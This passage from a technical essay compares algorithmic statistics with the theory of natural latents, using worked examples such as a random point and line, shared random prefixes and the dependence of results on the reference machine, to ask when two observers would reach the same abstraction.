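Therefore, if short programs can compute z from the point and from the line, z has almost no complexity. The proof, also outlined in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (Shen, 2011), counts pairs. Suppose the point and the line each determine a string z of complexity m. Given z, specifying the point takes only 2n − m more bits, and so does specifying the line. This leaves about M = 2^(2n−m) candidate points and as many candidate lines.

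Two different lines have at most one point in common, so each pair of candidate lines can meet at only one candidate point. There are about M²/2 pairs of lines. If each of the M points lay on d of the lines, the points would account for about M·d²/2 pairs, so d can be at most about √M. At most about M√M combinations therefore consist of a candidate line and a candidate point on it. Our pair is one of these, so we can describe it by z and a number of 3/2 · (2n − m) bits. The pair has complexity 3n, which gives

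3n ≤ m + 3/2 · (2n − m) = 3n − m/2.

Up to a logarithmic term, m must be zero.

The geometry also limits what can mediate between the point and the line. Knowing a mediator L leaves some candidates for each. Since the point and the line share no further information given L, nearly every candidate point must lie on nearly every candidate line. But two lines have at most one point in common, so L must leave essentially one candidate point or one candidate line.

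An inequality from Chernov and colleagues, which Alexey Milovanov quotes in *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning* (2015), makes this precise. For every string z,

K(z) + K(line|z)/2 + max{K(line|z)/2, K(point|z)} ≥ 3n − O(log n).

For a mediator of near-minimal length, K(L) + K(line|L) + K(point|L) is about 3n. Substituting this into the inequality shows that K(line|L) or K(point|L) must be close to zero. Every such mediator therefore contains either the whole line or the whole point.

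Alice could thus use the line as her latent, and Bob could use the point. Both latents mediate, and no smaller part of either would mediate. But for n = 5,000, Alice and Bob would each need another 5,000 bits to work out the other's latent. Neither latent is redundant, so the theorem does not apply, and nothing in the data favours one over the other.

They could reach agreement by communicating. If Alice sends the slope a, Bob can compute the intercept as b = v − au, and both then have the same 5,000-bit string. Someone who overhears only the slope learns nothing about the intercept. Andrei Romashchenko and Marius Zimand show in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (2017) that, in general, two parties can use such protocols to agree on a secret string about as long as their mutual information. This does not help in the bar, where the customer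 and the bartender can exchange very little. The string Alice and Bob agree on also depends on the protocol, since they would have shared the slope if Alice had sent the intercept.

### How common such pairs are

A point and a line of this kind are easy to produce, unlike the non-stochastic strings of algorithmic statistics, which almost never arise by chance. Anyone can generate the pair with 15,000 coin tosses, so it contains almost no information about the halting problem, and the independence postulate does not rule it out in the physical world.

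Muchnik also proves that every sufficiently complex string has a partner of this kind. For a string x of 10,000 bits, there is a string y of about the same complexity that shares about 5,000 bits with x. Any string with 5,000 bits of information about each has a complexity of at least about 7,500 bits.

Two strings can share nearly all their information and still have no extractable common part. Chernov and colleagues consider two random orthogonal k-dimensional subspaces of an m-dimensional space over a large finite field, with m greater than 2k. For k = 10 and m = 21, each subspace shares about 91 per cent of its information with the other, but no string of substantial complexity can be computed from each of them by a short program.

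In another of their examples, whether a natural latent exists depends on how much error the observers accept. Let x consist of n pairs of random blocks, each n bits long, and let y contain one block from each pair, chosen by coin toss. Every block in y also appears in x, and a few bits are enough to locate any one of them. Locating all of them takes n bits, one for each coin toss. If only logarithmic errors count as small, no redundant string is the largest, so there is no natural latent. If an error of n bits is acceptable, y is a natural latent of n² bits.

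The separate and joint complexities of two strings do not determine whether they have a natural latent. Two strings of 10,000 random bits with the same first half have the same three complexities as the point and the line, but they have a natural latent, which is their shared half.

### A criterion for three strings

For three strings, the complexities do settle the matter. Romashchenko (2003), in *A Criterion of Extractability of the Mutual Information*, considers strings a, b and c and asks when there is a string d that a short program can compute from each of them and that makes them independent. These are the two conditions for an algorithmic natural latent, published long before the term existed. Such a string exists if and only if

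I(a:b|c), I(a:c|b) and I(b:c|a)

are all negligible. In other words, any information that two of the strings share must also be in the third.

Three random points on a random line fail this test. Any two are independent, but given the first point, the second determines the line and so provides n bits about the third. The line mediates between the points, and any two points determine it, so it meets the weaker condition that we can recover the latent after removing any one part. But each point alone provides only n of the line's 2n bits.

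The easy half of the criterion is that a natural latent makes the three quantities small. If c determines d, then knowing c includes knowing d, and a and b share no information given d. For the harder half, Romashchenko (2021), in *Clustering with Respect to the Information Distance*, considers all strings with nearly the same complexities as c, alone and in combination with a and b. There are about 2ᵐ such strings, where m = K(c|a,b). If the three quantities are small, any two of these strings share about as much information as a and b do, so we can describe either one from the other with about m bits.

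The latent then comes from a general theorem about sets that have about 2ᵐ members and in which m bits are enough to get from any member to any other. Every such set has a core, a string that a short program can compute from every member and from which about m bits are enough to specify any member. To find the core, a program lists all sets of this kind, skipping any that overlap heavily with one already listed. The core is the position in this list of a set that overlaps heavily with the original set. It is easy to compute from a member because only a few of the listed sets can contain the same string without overlapping heavily.

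Romashchenko connects the theorem to experiments in which researchers used compressors to group texts by language or pieces of music by genre. These groups seem to have a core, such as the vocabulary of the language. The theorem shows that a core must exist if the group is large and dense enough, but the group must be enormous. If it takes 1,000 bits to get from one glass of beer to another, the group needs close to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible glasses, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the few glasses in a bar.

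## One example on which the two accounts disagree

Several of the natural latents above were strings of coin tosses, such as the common half of two random strings. In algorithmic statistics, coin tosses are the standard example of noise. Vitányi describes the bits of a typical coin-toss sequence as "meaningless information, random noise". But *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* calls the latent the "signal" in the data and the remainders the "noise". The two theories therefore disagree about random information that several objects share, as a small example shows. None of the works discussed so far contains the calculation, but it follows from their definitions.

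### A random prefix that two strings share

Let a be a string of 1,000 random bits, and let r₁ and r₂ be independent random strings of 9,000 bits each. The data are

x₁ = a r₁ and x₂ = a r₂,

so each string has 10,000 bits and both begin with the same 1,000. We can ignore the few bits it takes to specify lengths like these.

Taken alone, x₁ is incompressible, with a complexity of about 10,000 bits, so its minimal sufficient statistic is the set of all 10,000-bit strings. All of x₁, including a, therefore counts as noise. The same is true of x₂.

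Perhaps a looks like noise only because we have left out the second string. We can check this by treating the pair as a single object of 20,000 bits. Its complexity is about 19,000, because a description needs to include a only once. The set of all pairs of 10,000-bit strings is no longer sufficient, since it is 1,000 bits above the sufficiency line. The set of all pairs that agree on their first 1,000 bits takes only about ten more bits to describe, and its log-size is 1,000 + 9,000 + 9,000 = 19,000. This set is on the sufficiency line and is the minimal sufficient statistic of the pair.

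The only structure the joint analysis finds is that the strings have the same first 1,000 bits. The model doesn't specify those bits, so the second part of the description has to give a, along with r₁ and r₂, and a counts as noise. Even if a million strings begin with a, the minimal model records only that they all agree on their first 1,000 bits, and a is still noise.

The algorithmic natural latent of x₁ and x₂ is a itself. It satisfies mediation because a, r₁ and r₂ together take 19,000 bits, and redundancy because a and either remainder together take 10,000 bits. This latent does not include the fact of copying, which was the only structure in the joint model. The copying appears only in the use of one latent for both strings.

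| Data | What the model fixes | Model + remainder, in bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | Only the length | 0 + 10,000 = 10,000 | Minimal sufficient statistic |
| x₁ alone | The prefix a | 1,000 + 9,000 = 10,000 | Sufficient but not minimal |
| Both strings | Only the lengths | 0 + 20,000 = 20,000 | Not sufficient |
| Both strings | Agreement on the first 1,000 bits | 0 + 19,000 = 19,000 | Minimal sufficient statistic |
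| Both strings | The prefix a | 1,000 + 18,000 = 19,000 | Sufficient but not minimal; a is the natural latent |

Algorithmic statistics would also select a if we restricted the models of the pair. Suppose we allow only models that draw both strings independently from one set S of complexity k. A description of the pair then consists of S and two positions in it. Since each string has a complexity of 10,000 bits, each position takes at least 10,000 − k bits, and the total is at least

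k + 2(10,000 − k) = 20,000 − k.

This can be as low as 19,000 only if k is at least 1,000. The set of all strings that begin with a achieves this, so it is the minimal sufficient statistic in this family. Without the restriction, there is a much simpler model, because a set of pairs can directly express the agreement between the strings.

### Redundancy as a shared sufficient statistic

According to the table, the set of strings that begin with a is on the sufficiency lines of both x₁ and x₂. This holds for redundant strings in general, provided the programs halt.

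Redundancy requires that, for each object xᵢ, the latent L and a remainder pᵢ together be about as short as the shortest description of xᵢ. Vitányi calls a total function f sufficient for x if K(f), plus the length of the shortest input on which f outputs x, equals K(x). If L is a program that halts on every remainder, the two requirements are the same, and a redundant string is a sufficient statistic for all of the objects at once. A reviewer of the bar post suspected this connection with sophistication.

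Both theories select a sufficient statistic, but algorithmic statistics takes the simplest one for the data, while a natural latent, when one exists, is the most informative one that the objects have in common. It is the most informative because a short program can compute every other redundant string from it. For x₁ and x₂, the common candidates include the empty string, the first 300 bits of a, and a itself. The simplest sufficient statistic is the empty string, and the natural latent is a.

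The bar post does not require L to halt on every remainder. In algorithmic statistics, the theory fails without that requirement, because the universal machine becomes a minimal model of every string. Natural latents are less vulnerable, because mediation excludes the universal machine whenever the objects share a substantial amount of information. In this example, if L is the universal machine and the remainders are the shortest programs for x₁ and x₂, redundancy holds. But the whole description takes 20,000 bits, 1,000 too many, so mediation fails.

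Without the halting requirement, a redundant string need not be a sufficient statistic. Suppose an antistochastic string has 10,000 bits and complexity 5,000. Let L be the first half of its shortest program, with an instruction to attach the remainder and run the result. Together, L and the second half describe the string in about as few bits as possible, so L satisfies the redundancy condition for this string. If L halted on every remainder, it would be a sufficient model of about 2,500 bits. But a sufficient model of an antistochastic string must be about as complex as the string, so L must run forever on some remainders.

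For most data, we can close this gap by adding a time limit to L. If L produces every xᵢ from its remainder within a limit that takes few bits to specify, we can stop it at that limit. The new program halts on every input and is hardly longer than L, so it is a sufficient statistic for each object. We don't need the time limit in the shared-prefix example, because a program that prints a and then copies its input always halts.

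### Why one object is not enough

With only one object, mediation and redundancy become the same condition, which is that the latent and a single remainder must together be about as short as possible. Every optimal two-part description meets this condition, so the latent of x₁ alone could be the empty string, the first j bits for any j, or all of x₁. It could also be the last 5,000 bits, which have nothing in common with the first 5,000.

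The uniqueness theorem for natural latents does not exclude any of these choices, because its proof requires two strings that the latent connects. The probabilistic theory does not exclude any either, because any function of a single variable satisfies its conditions when there is no second part. Algorithmic statistics chooses between optimal descriptions with a further rule, to prefer the simplest model. For x₁ this rule selects a model with almost no content.

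A second object can replace this rule. Suppose we again take the first j bits of x₁ as the latent, but now require it to work for both strings:

- If j is below 1,000, the description of the pair repeats part of a, and the mediation error is 1,000 − j bits.
- If j is above 1,000, the latent includes bits that x₂ doesn't need, and the redundancy error is j − 1,000 bits.

Both errors vanish only at j = 1,000. The last 5,000 bits of x₁ fail both conditions, because x₂ contains none of them and they do not include *a*.

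Fisher's criterion for a sufficient statistic could have selected a from x₁ alone, but only with an extra assumption. If a statistician assumes that the source produces a fixed 1,000-bit prefix followed by coin tosses, the prefix is the unknown parameter, and the minimal sufficient statistic of x₁ is its first 1,000 bits. But nothing in x₁ supports choosing 1,000 over 500 or 2,000. Comparing x₁ with x₂ shows where the common part ends, so the statistician no longer has to assume the prefix's length.

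The latent therefore also depends on which string we compare with x₁. If a third string shares only the first 400 bits of x₁, those bits are the latent of the pair. If a fourth string contains a copy of the last 2,000 bits of x₁, the latent is those 2,000 bits. If the other string is unrelated, the latent is empty. So any part of x₁ can be structure in the second sense, depending on the comparison, whereas the minimal sufficient statistic of x₁ stays the same.

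*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* makes a similar point with a mixed sample of tulips and sunflowers. The sunflowers are yellow and generally over 1.5 metres tall, and the tulips are red and less than a metre tall. Height and colour are correlated in the sample as a whole but not within either species, so the species is a natural latent over the two measurements. The description "red and under a metre tall" is natural only relative to this dataset, and the guide does not conclude that it is the true definition of a tulip. If someone painted all the tulips blue, the model would have to change.

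### A picture with several sufficient statistics

Vereshchagin and Vitányi's example of a "hierarchy of sufficient statistics" also raises the problem of choosing between optimal descriptions. They represent a picture as a long string and cut it into patches of equal length. The number of ones in a patch represents its colour, such as cobalt blue, and their arrangement determines how typical a cobalt blue it is. The sequence of colours makes up the image. A statistic may describe all of this or as little as the colour of a single patch, but it is sufficient only if the rest of the picture is typical.

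We can see how a second picture would choose between levels by using made-up numbers. Suppose a style is a set of possible images that takes 300 bits to describe. Picking one image from this set takes another 2,000 bits, and arranging the ones within all the patches takes 50,000 more. Suppose also that every image in the set allows about equally many arrangements. If our picture is typical at each level, its complexity is 52,300 bits, and three of its sufficient models are:

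- **The style**, with 300 bits in the model and 52,000 in the remainder. This is the natural latent if the second picture shows a different image in the same style.
- **The image**, with 2,300 bits in the model and 50,000 in the remainder. This is the natural latent if the second picture shows the same image with a new arrangement of ones in each patch.
- **The whole picture**, with 52,300 bits in the model and none in the remainder. This is the natural latent if the second picture is an exact copy.

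Algorithmic statistics would select the style over the other two, or a still simpler model, since ordinary strings have nearly trivial minimal models. A viewer interested in the image would have to override this choice. In the theory of natural latents, the relation between the two pictures determines the level, and the viewer's interest affects it only through the choice of pictures to compare. When the second picture is an exact copy of the first, the theory counts every accidental detail of the patches as structure, because both pictures contain it.

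### What a description is for

Each theory gives a good answer to a different question about an object. Algorithmic statistics identifies what kind of thing the object is. In one of Vitányi's examples, someone records an alternating sequence of ones and zeros and stops at a random moment, after 13 repetitions of the pattern. The model, a machine that repeats the pattern, describes what kind of sequence this is. Its input, the number 13, depends only on when the recording stopped, so it makes sense to treat that number as accidental.

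Describing only an object's kind is enough if any other object of that kind would do equally well. This is why someone sending a picture of rain can let the receiver place the drops at random. But suppose a second camera photographed the same shower at the same moment. The drops in the original picture would match those in the second photograph, but the receiver's would not. Similarly, if we replace x₁ with 10,000 new coin tosses, the new string is just as typical as the old one, but it does not share the 1,000 bits that x₁ shared with x₂.

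Natural latents keep this kind of information because they concern what we can learn about one thing from another. An earlier essay, *Why is abstraction useful?*, describes abstraction in practice as keeping the information relevant to things "far away" and discarding the rest. One example is a road trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The route through the Bay Area matters for planning the route within Los Angeles only through the choice of highway in between and the approximate arrival time. The driver could choose the highway by tossing a coin. In algorithmic statistics the result would be pure noise, but the driver would still need it to plan the last part of the trip.

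Algorithmic statistics treats the planets' masses as part of the noise in a table of planetary observations. A second table from another century, with its own measurement errors, would depend on the same masses, so they would belong to the natural latent of the two tables, to the precision that each table determines them. Astronomers have good reason to include them, since the masses also help predict observations that neither table contains.

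However, natural latents do not capture regularities that occur in only one of the objects. Suppose we replace r₁ with 9,000 zeros, so that x₁ consists of a followed by zeros, and leave x₂ as it was. In algorithmic statistics, the minimal model of x₁ is then the set of all 10,000-bit strings that end in 9,000 zeros, and a is the noise. The natural latent of x₁ and x₂ is still a, and the instruction to print 9,000 zeros goes into the remainder for x₁, which the bar post calls "noise". The two theories divide x₁ into the same two parts but disagree about which part is structure.

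Even a regularity that both objects share may add almost nothing to the natural latent. Let r₁ be random again, but let a be the first 1,000 binary digits of π. A short program can print a, so the two strings now share only a few bits of information, and the natural latent is too small to distinguish from the error terms. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* treats this as an advantage, because such a match is not evidence of contact. But under algorithmic statistics, x₁ now has structure even when considered by itself, since the set of strings that begin with these digits shortens its description by about 1,000 bits.

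## What each account must take as given

The natural latent in the shared-prefix example depended on which second string we chose. An abstraction is objective to the extent that it stays the same when such choices change. The two accounts leave several other choices to the observer, and some matter far more than others.

### The reference machine

Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the invariance theorem helps observers who fix their machines before studying an ever longer sequence, but does not limit how much machines chosen for a given string can differ.

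In 1965, Kolmogorov expected complexities measured on different reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands (quoted in Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004, *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*). A difference of a few hundred bits is negligible for the text of *War and Peace*, Kolmogorov's example, but matters a great deal for small structures.

Suppose a rule takes 50 bits to state on Alice's machine, and knowing it shortens the rest of the description by 3.5 per cent. On Bob's machine the rule takes 550 bits, because Bob also needs a 500-bit program that translates from Alice's language. For a string of 10,000 bits, Alice's two-part description takes 50 + 9,650 = 9,700 bits, so she counts the rule as structure. Bob's takes 550 + 9,650 = 10,200 bits, which is longer than the string, so he treats the string as noise. For a string of a million bits, the rule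 saves 35,000 bits, and both accept it. They disagree about strings between roughly 1,400 and 15,700 bits long.

An algorithmic natural latent of 50 bits has the same problem. If the translation program is 500 bits long, the uniqueness theorem allows the two observers' latents to differ by more bits than the whole latent contains. For a latent of 50,000 bits, 500 bits is only one per cent of its length.

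Changing the machine can change the size of a minimal sufficient statistic by much more than a constant. In *The problem of Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans describe machines on which every model except {x} takes a constant number of extra bits to describe, and this penalty can be as large as one likes. With a penalty of 500 bits, the model that records the number of heads in our coin sequence gives a total of 9,689 bits, while {x} still gives 9,189. If the slack is below 500 bits, {x} is the only sufficient model left, and the structure in the sequence jumps from 13 bits to 9,189. A slack of 600 bits would make the coin model sufficient again, but an observer has to know the penalty to choose the slack.

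Bloem and colleagues also describe machines that fail in the opposite direction. On these machines, the simplest acceptable model of any ordinary string is a universal machine with an enormous time limit, which contains nothing specific to the string. Their paper *Two problems for sophistication* (2015) concludes that it may be impossible to quantify structure objectively. This doesn't contradict the theorem that minimal models are nearly unique, because the theorem's error terms grow with log n and eventually exceed any fixed penalty, although log n is only about 13 for a string of 10,000 bits.

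Algorithmic natural latents do not jump in this way, because a new machine changes each complexity in the mediation and redundancy conditions by at most a constant. The possible disagreement therefore grows by a small multiple of that constant. In the shared-prefix example, a latent made of the first j bits had an error of |1,000 − j| bits. If the observers tolerate another 500 bits of error, they can choose any j from 500 to 1,500, but not the whole string.

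One remedy would be to agree on a natural machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding programs, and suggests that it is easier to argue for a natural encoding than for a natural machine. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid the choice. Unnatural machines should be hard for others to emulate, so Müller studied a random process in which universal machines keep emulating one another. If the process had a stable long-run distribution, that distribution would measure how natural each machine is. Müller proved that no such distribution exists over all machines, and gave a physical interpretation suggesting that every other attempt to remove the machine-dependent constants must fail too. Restricting the process to certain classes of machine helps somewhat but requires choosing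 the class.

Pruss (2026) raises a related difficulty. Much of the point of a scientific revolution is to create a language in which the world can be described more simply. We would like to measure simplicity in a language that fits the world, but we cannot choose that language before making the discoveries it was supposed to help us make.

### The probability distribution

The probabilistic theory of natural latents assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of the two parts, though *Natural Latents* allows them to disagree about anything else they observe. The theory needs no reference machine, because entropy does not depend on a programming language.

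Real observers rarely meet this condition exactly. Chemists kept their concept of water after discovering that it is H₂O, although the discovery changed many of their predictions. General relativity and Newtonian gravity, one of the theory's motivating examples, also make slightly different predictions.

Even a very small disagreement about probabilities can lead to very different natural latents. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of a million bits. Alice believes that they are independent coin tosses, so a constant is a natural latent for her. Bob assigns probability 0.999 to the same hypothesis and 0.001 to the second string being a copy of the first. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. Bob's natural latent is the string itself if there was copying and a constant otherwise. Either string determines this latent to within about 0.01 bits on average, and the latent accounts for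 everything the strings share. It contains about 1,000 bits on average, and Alice's constant determines none of them.

Wentworth and Lorell raise the weakness themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. A commenter replied that realistic agents with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate latent and a probability for each. In our example, Bob would use a constant under one hypothesis and the copied string under the other. Anyone who considered both hypotheses could do the same, but Alice never considered copying.

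In a 2025 online discussion of *Natural Latents*, one participant granted that the theorems are not always robust to approximate agreement, "though the Solomonoff version is". The Solomonoff version is robust in the copying example. Its algorithmic conditions apply to the two actual strings, so averaging cannot hide a rare case. The latent is the million-bit string if the strings are copies and empty if they are unrelated. Alice cannot overlook the copying either, because Kolmogorov complexity is defined over all programs, including the short one that prints a string twice.

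A reference machine, in effect, already contains a distribution. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing nonzero starting weights for a very broad class of hypotheses. If a predictor gives a hypothesis the starting weight w, its total loss never exceeds that hypothesis's own loss by more than log 1/w bits. Alice loses a million bits when copying happens because she ruled it out. If she had given it a weight of one in a thousand, she would have lost at most about 10 bits more than the copying hypothesis does.

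The algorithmic version therefore doesn't require observers to agree on a distribution, but their background knowledge must be similar enough that a short program can translate between their descriptions. Suppose Bob's machine has a ten-million-bit encyclopaedia built in and Alice's does not, and two documents quote the same 5,000-bit passage from it. Alice's latent is the passage. Bob's is a page reference, because he needs only a few dozen bits to locate the passage. To convert Bob's latent into hers, Alice needs either the passage or the encyclopaedia.

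Small differences in what the observers see loosen the theorem's bound only slightly. Suppose Alice and Bob have slightly different records of each object, and d extra bits are enough to compute either record from the other. Alice's latent is then at most about d bits harder to recover from Bob's records than from her own, and the theorem's bound on what Bob's latent leaves undetermined about hers grows by at most about 2d bits.

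### The division into parts

Natural latents also require observers to agree on how to divide the world. Consider a string made of four blocks, *u v u v*, where *u* and *v* are independent random strings of 1,000 bits. The latent depends on where we draw the line:

| First part | Second part | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 1 and 2 | Blocks 3 and 4 | *u* and *v*, 2,000 bits |
| Block 1 | Blocks 2, 3 and 4 | *u*, 1,000 bits |
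| Blocks 1, 2 and 3 | Block 4 | *v*, 1,000 bits |
| Blocks 1 and 3 | Blocks 2 and 4 | Empty |

If each block is a separate part, there is no natural latent. A latent would have to include *u* to account for what blocks 1 and 3 share, but *u* cannot be determined from block 2. The uniqueness theorem holds within each row, but it does not apply when Alice uses the first row and Bob uses the last. In a gas at equilibrium, the division hardly matters, because any two large chunks that are far enough apart give the same temperature.

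The single-object account doesn't need a division. Its minimal model of *u v u v* is the set of all 4,000-bit strings whose second half repeats the first, however anyone groups the blocks. An observer must still decide where the object begins and ends, because someone who receives only the first 2,000 bits will find only noise.

A 2025 attempt to build hierarchies of abstractions depends less on grouping. It starts from a list of variables. For every possible group of them, it collects the information that all members contain, then removes whatever a larger group containing this one also shares. The groups with information left form the hierarchy. For our four blocks, this gives *u* for blocks 1 and 3 and *v* for blocks 2 and 4, which is enough to work out every row of the table. Alice and Bob then only have to agree on the blocks.

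In one of its examples, a toy shop, all the products share one piece of information, the toys share a second, toy cars share a third, and construction toys share a fourth. A LEGO car contains all four. The concept of a toy is the first two pieces together, because the second only records what must be added to "product" to get "toy".

The method assumes that shared information can always be extracted as a separate variable, an assumption that fails for the point and the line. It also needs extra variables for information that appears only when variables are combined, which makes the description longer than necessary. The result also depends on the starting variables. If we move the boundaries between our blocks by 500 bits, the halves of *u* and *v* fall in different blocks, and the method finds three shared pieces instead of two.

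A second proposal from 2025 compares several world models instead of several objects, and so avoids having to divide the world. It treats each agent's world model as a function from observations to predictions or actions, and uses only the function's input-output behaviour. It aims to write each model as a chain of smaller functions, some of them shared between chains, so that the complexities of the functions add up to the joint complexity of the models.

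Suppose, for example, that two agents' models have complexities of 5,000 and 6,000 bits and a joint complexity of 8,000 bits. The models might share a 3,000-bit function that maps what an agent sees to beliefs about strawberries. This function would be the agents' common concept of a strawberry. The remaining 2,000 bits of the first model and 3,000 bits of the second would specify how each agent draws conclusions from these beliefs.

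This removes the need to say in advance which things are objects. But the world models now take the place of the glasses in the bar, so the limits of algorithmic natural latents apply again. Two models may share 3,000 bits that no single function contains. The result also depends on which agents we compare, and two agents who learned from the same textbook will share its mistakes. Most importantly, an abstraction is objective only if other observers would have to reach it too, and this method finds only what particular observers have in common.

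The same method could compare the many hypotheses that one agent considers. A critic objected that looking for common parts in many detailed hypotheses would produce broken concepts. The critic argued that detailed hypotheses share the concept of a tree because they all inherited it from a single, more general hypothesis. The proposer accepted that picture but thought an adequate comparison of the detailed hypotheses would recover it.

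### What the observer cares about

A reviewer of the bar post objected that people's categories depend partly on their values. Agents care more about features that affect their decisions, and a theory that only measures shared information cannot account for this. The reviewer suggested that rate-distortion theory might help.

Suppose a forager and a painter look at the same mushroom. The forager needs to know only whether it is poisonous, so a one-bit description is enough. The painter needs the colours and can ignore the poison. If we express each purpose as a distortion measure, rate-distortion theory determines the best description of each length for each person. Two foragers with the same measure should agree, but they supply the measure themselves, so the theory must take it as given, like any other restriction on the models.

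Defenders of natural latents can reply that purposes affect which latents an agent uses, but not what the latents are. Any piece of the mushroom reveals its species, and if the species determines whether it is poisonous, the forager's category is a function of the botanist's, even if the forager has no interest in botany. We can also expect agents with different purposes to need many of the same latents. The common features of cats are spread over all cats, while one cat's genome is spread only over that cat's cells, so many more agents will have some use for the first latent.

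I think this reply works for categories like species, but it fails for categories that depend on a relation to the agent.

A weed is a plant that grows where a gardener does not want it, so we cannot identify one from the plant's parts alone. We could count the gardener's behaviour as one of the parts, but then our choice of parts would depend on a purpose. Some important differences may also be too small for the algorithmic theory to capture. If poisonous and harmless specimens differed only in a few bits of one gene, the difference would be smaller than the theory's error terms, although a forager's life might depend on it.

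### What two real observers could check

Neither account includes a method for finding the abstraction it defines. According to *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022), observers can at least approximate the structure function from above, as they can K itself.

The size of the minimal model is harder to estimate because finding a simpler model lowers the estimate, but finding a shorter program for the data can show that the current model was not sufficient, which raises the estimate again. *m-sophistication* (2010) proves that no algorithm can approximate coarse sophistication by steadily improving bounds from above or from below, even if a very large error is allowed. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* notes that, in practice, one has to search through the possible models and, for each model, the possible ways of specifying the data.

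It is also impossible to prove that a particular string has a lot of structure. If a string's minimal model has m bits, its complexity is at least about m, and any fixed proof system can prove such lower bounds only up to some limit, for much the same reason that no program computes K. Finzi and colleagues report that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines.

Real observers have to use computable approximations, which need not lead them to agree. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. Bob's predictor may learn the sequence that Alice's can't, and vice versa, so the two can go on disagreeing however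 much data they see.

Some claims can still be checked. Alice can show Bob that her latent is redundant by giving him a short program that computes it from each object, which he can run. She cannot prove mediation in the same way, because that requires a lower bound on the joint complexity of the objects. Bob can refute a claim of mediation by finding something else that the objects share, but his failure to find anything proves little. For example, the seed of a secure pseudorandom generator and its output look unrelated to any observer with realistic resources. The probabilistic conditions are easier to check when the distribution is explicit and small. For Carol's two batches of coin flips, *Natural Latents* calculates the redundancy error with a short script that covers about a million combinations.

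Alice and Bob can also check directly whether they agree. If a short program turns her latent into his and another turns his into hers, they have the same abstraction in the sense of the theorem, whether or not they can prove that it is natural. The same test works for two proposed minimal models. Failing to find such programs does not prove that the latents or models differ, since short programs may exist that neither Alice nor Bob has found.

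### What would settle the disagreements

For the reference machine, it would be useful to know how large the constants are between languages that people would actually choose. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) expresses the hope that there is a set of natural programming languages whose output distributions converge. One could run all short programs in several simple languages and compare how often each string appears. Close agreement would support Kolmogorov's guess, at least for those languages. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of machine a fundamental problem. For sequences as short as those in that paper, the test would also show whether the constants exceed the complexities.

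Resolving the dispute about distributions would require a theorem on approximate agreement. The copying example shows that it is not enough for the observers to give every event nearly the same probability, so the theorem would also have to limit the ratio between their probabilities for rare events, or limit how much information the parts can share when a rare event happens. The algorithmic account still needs a bound on how much background knowledge the observers must have in common.

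Researchers could partly test whether the choice of parts matters by dividing the same data in many ways and checking which latents persist. A latent like temperature should persist across most divisions into large, distant chunks, while the latents of the four-block string should not. A theorem identifying a broad class of divisions that all give the same latent would be more useful, because observers would then have to agree only on the class rather than on a particular division.

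Testing the objection about values would require comparing agents that have different goals but share an environment. *Natural Latents* cites evidence that different neural networks largely converge on common internal representations, but this bears on the objection only if the networks were also trained for different goals. If short programs could translate between the concepts of networks with very different goals, that would favour the reply that goals select among latents without changing them. If such programs worked only between networks with similar goals, the reviewer would be right that a theory of shared information leaves out something essential.
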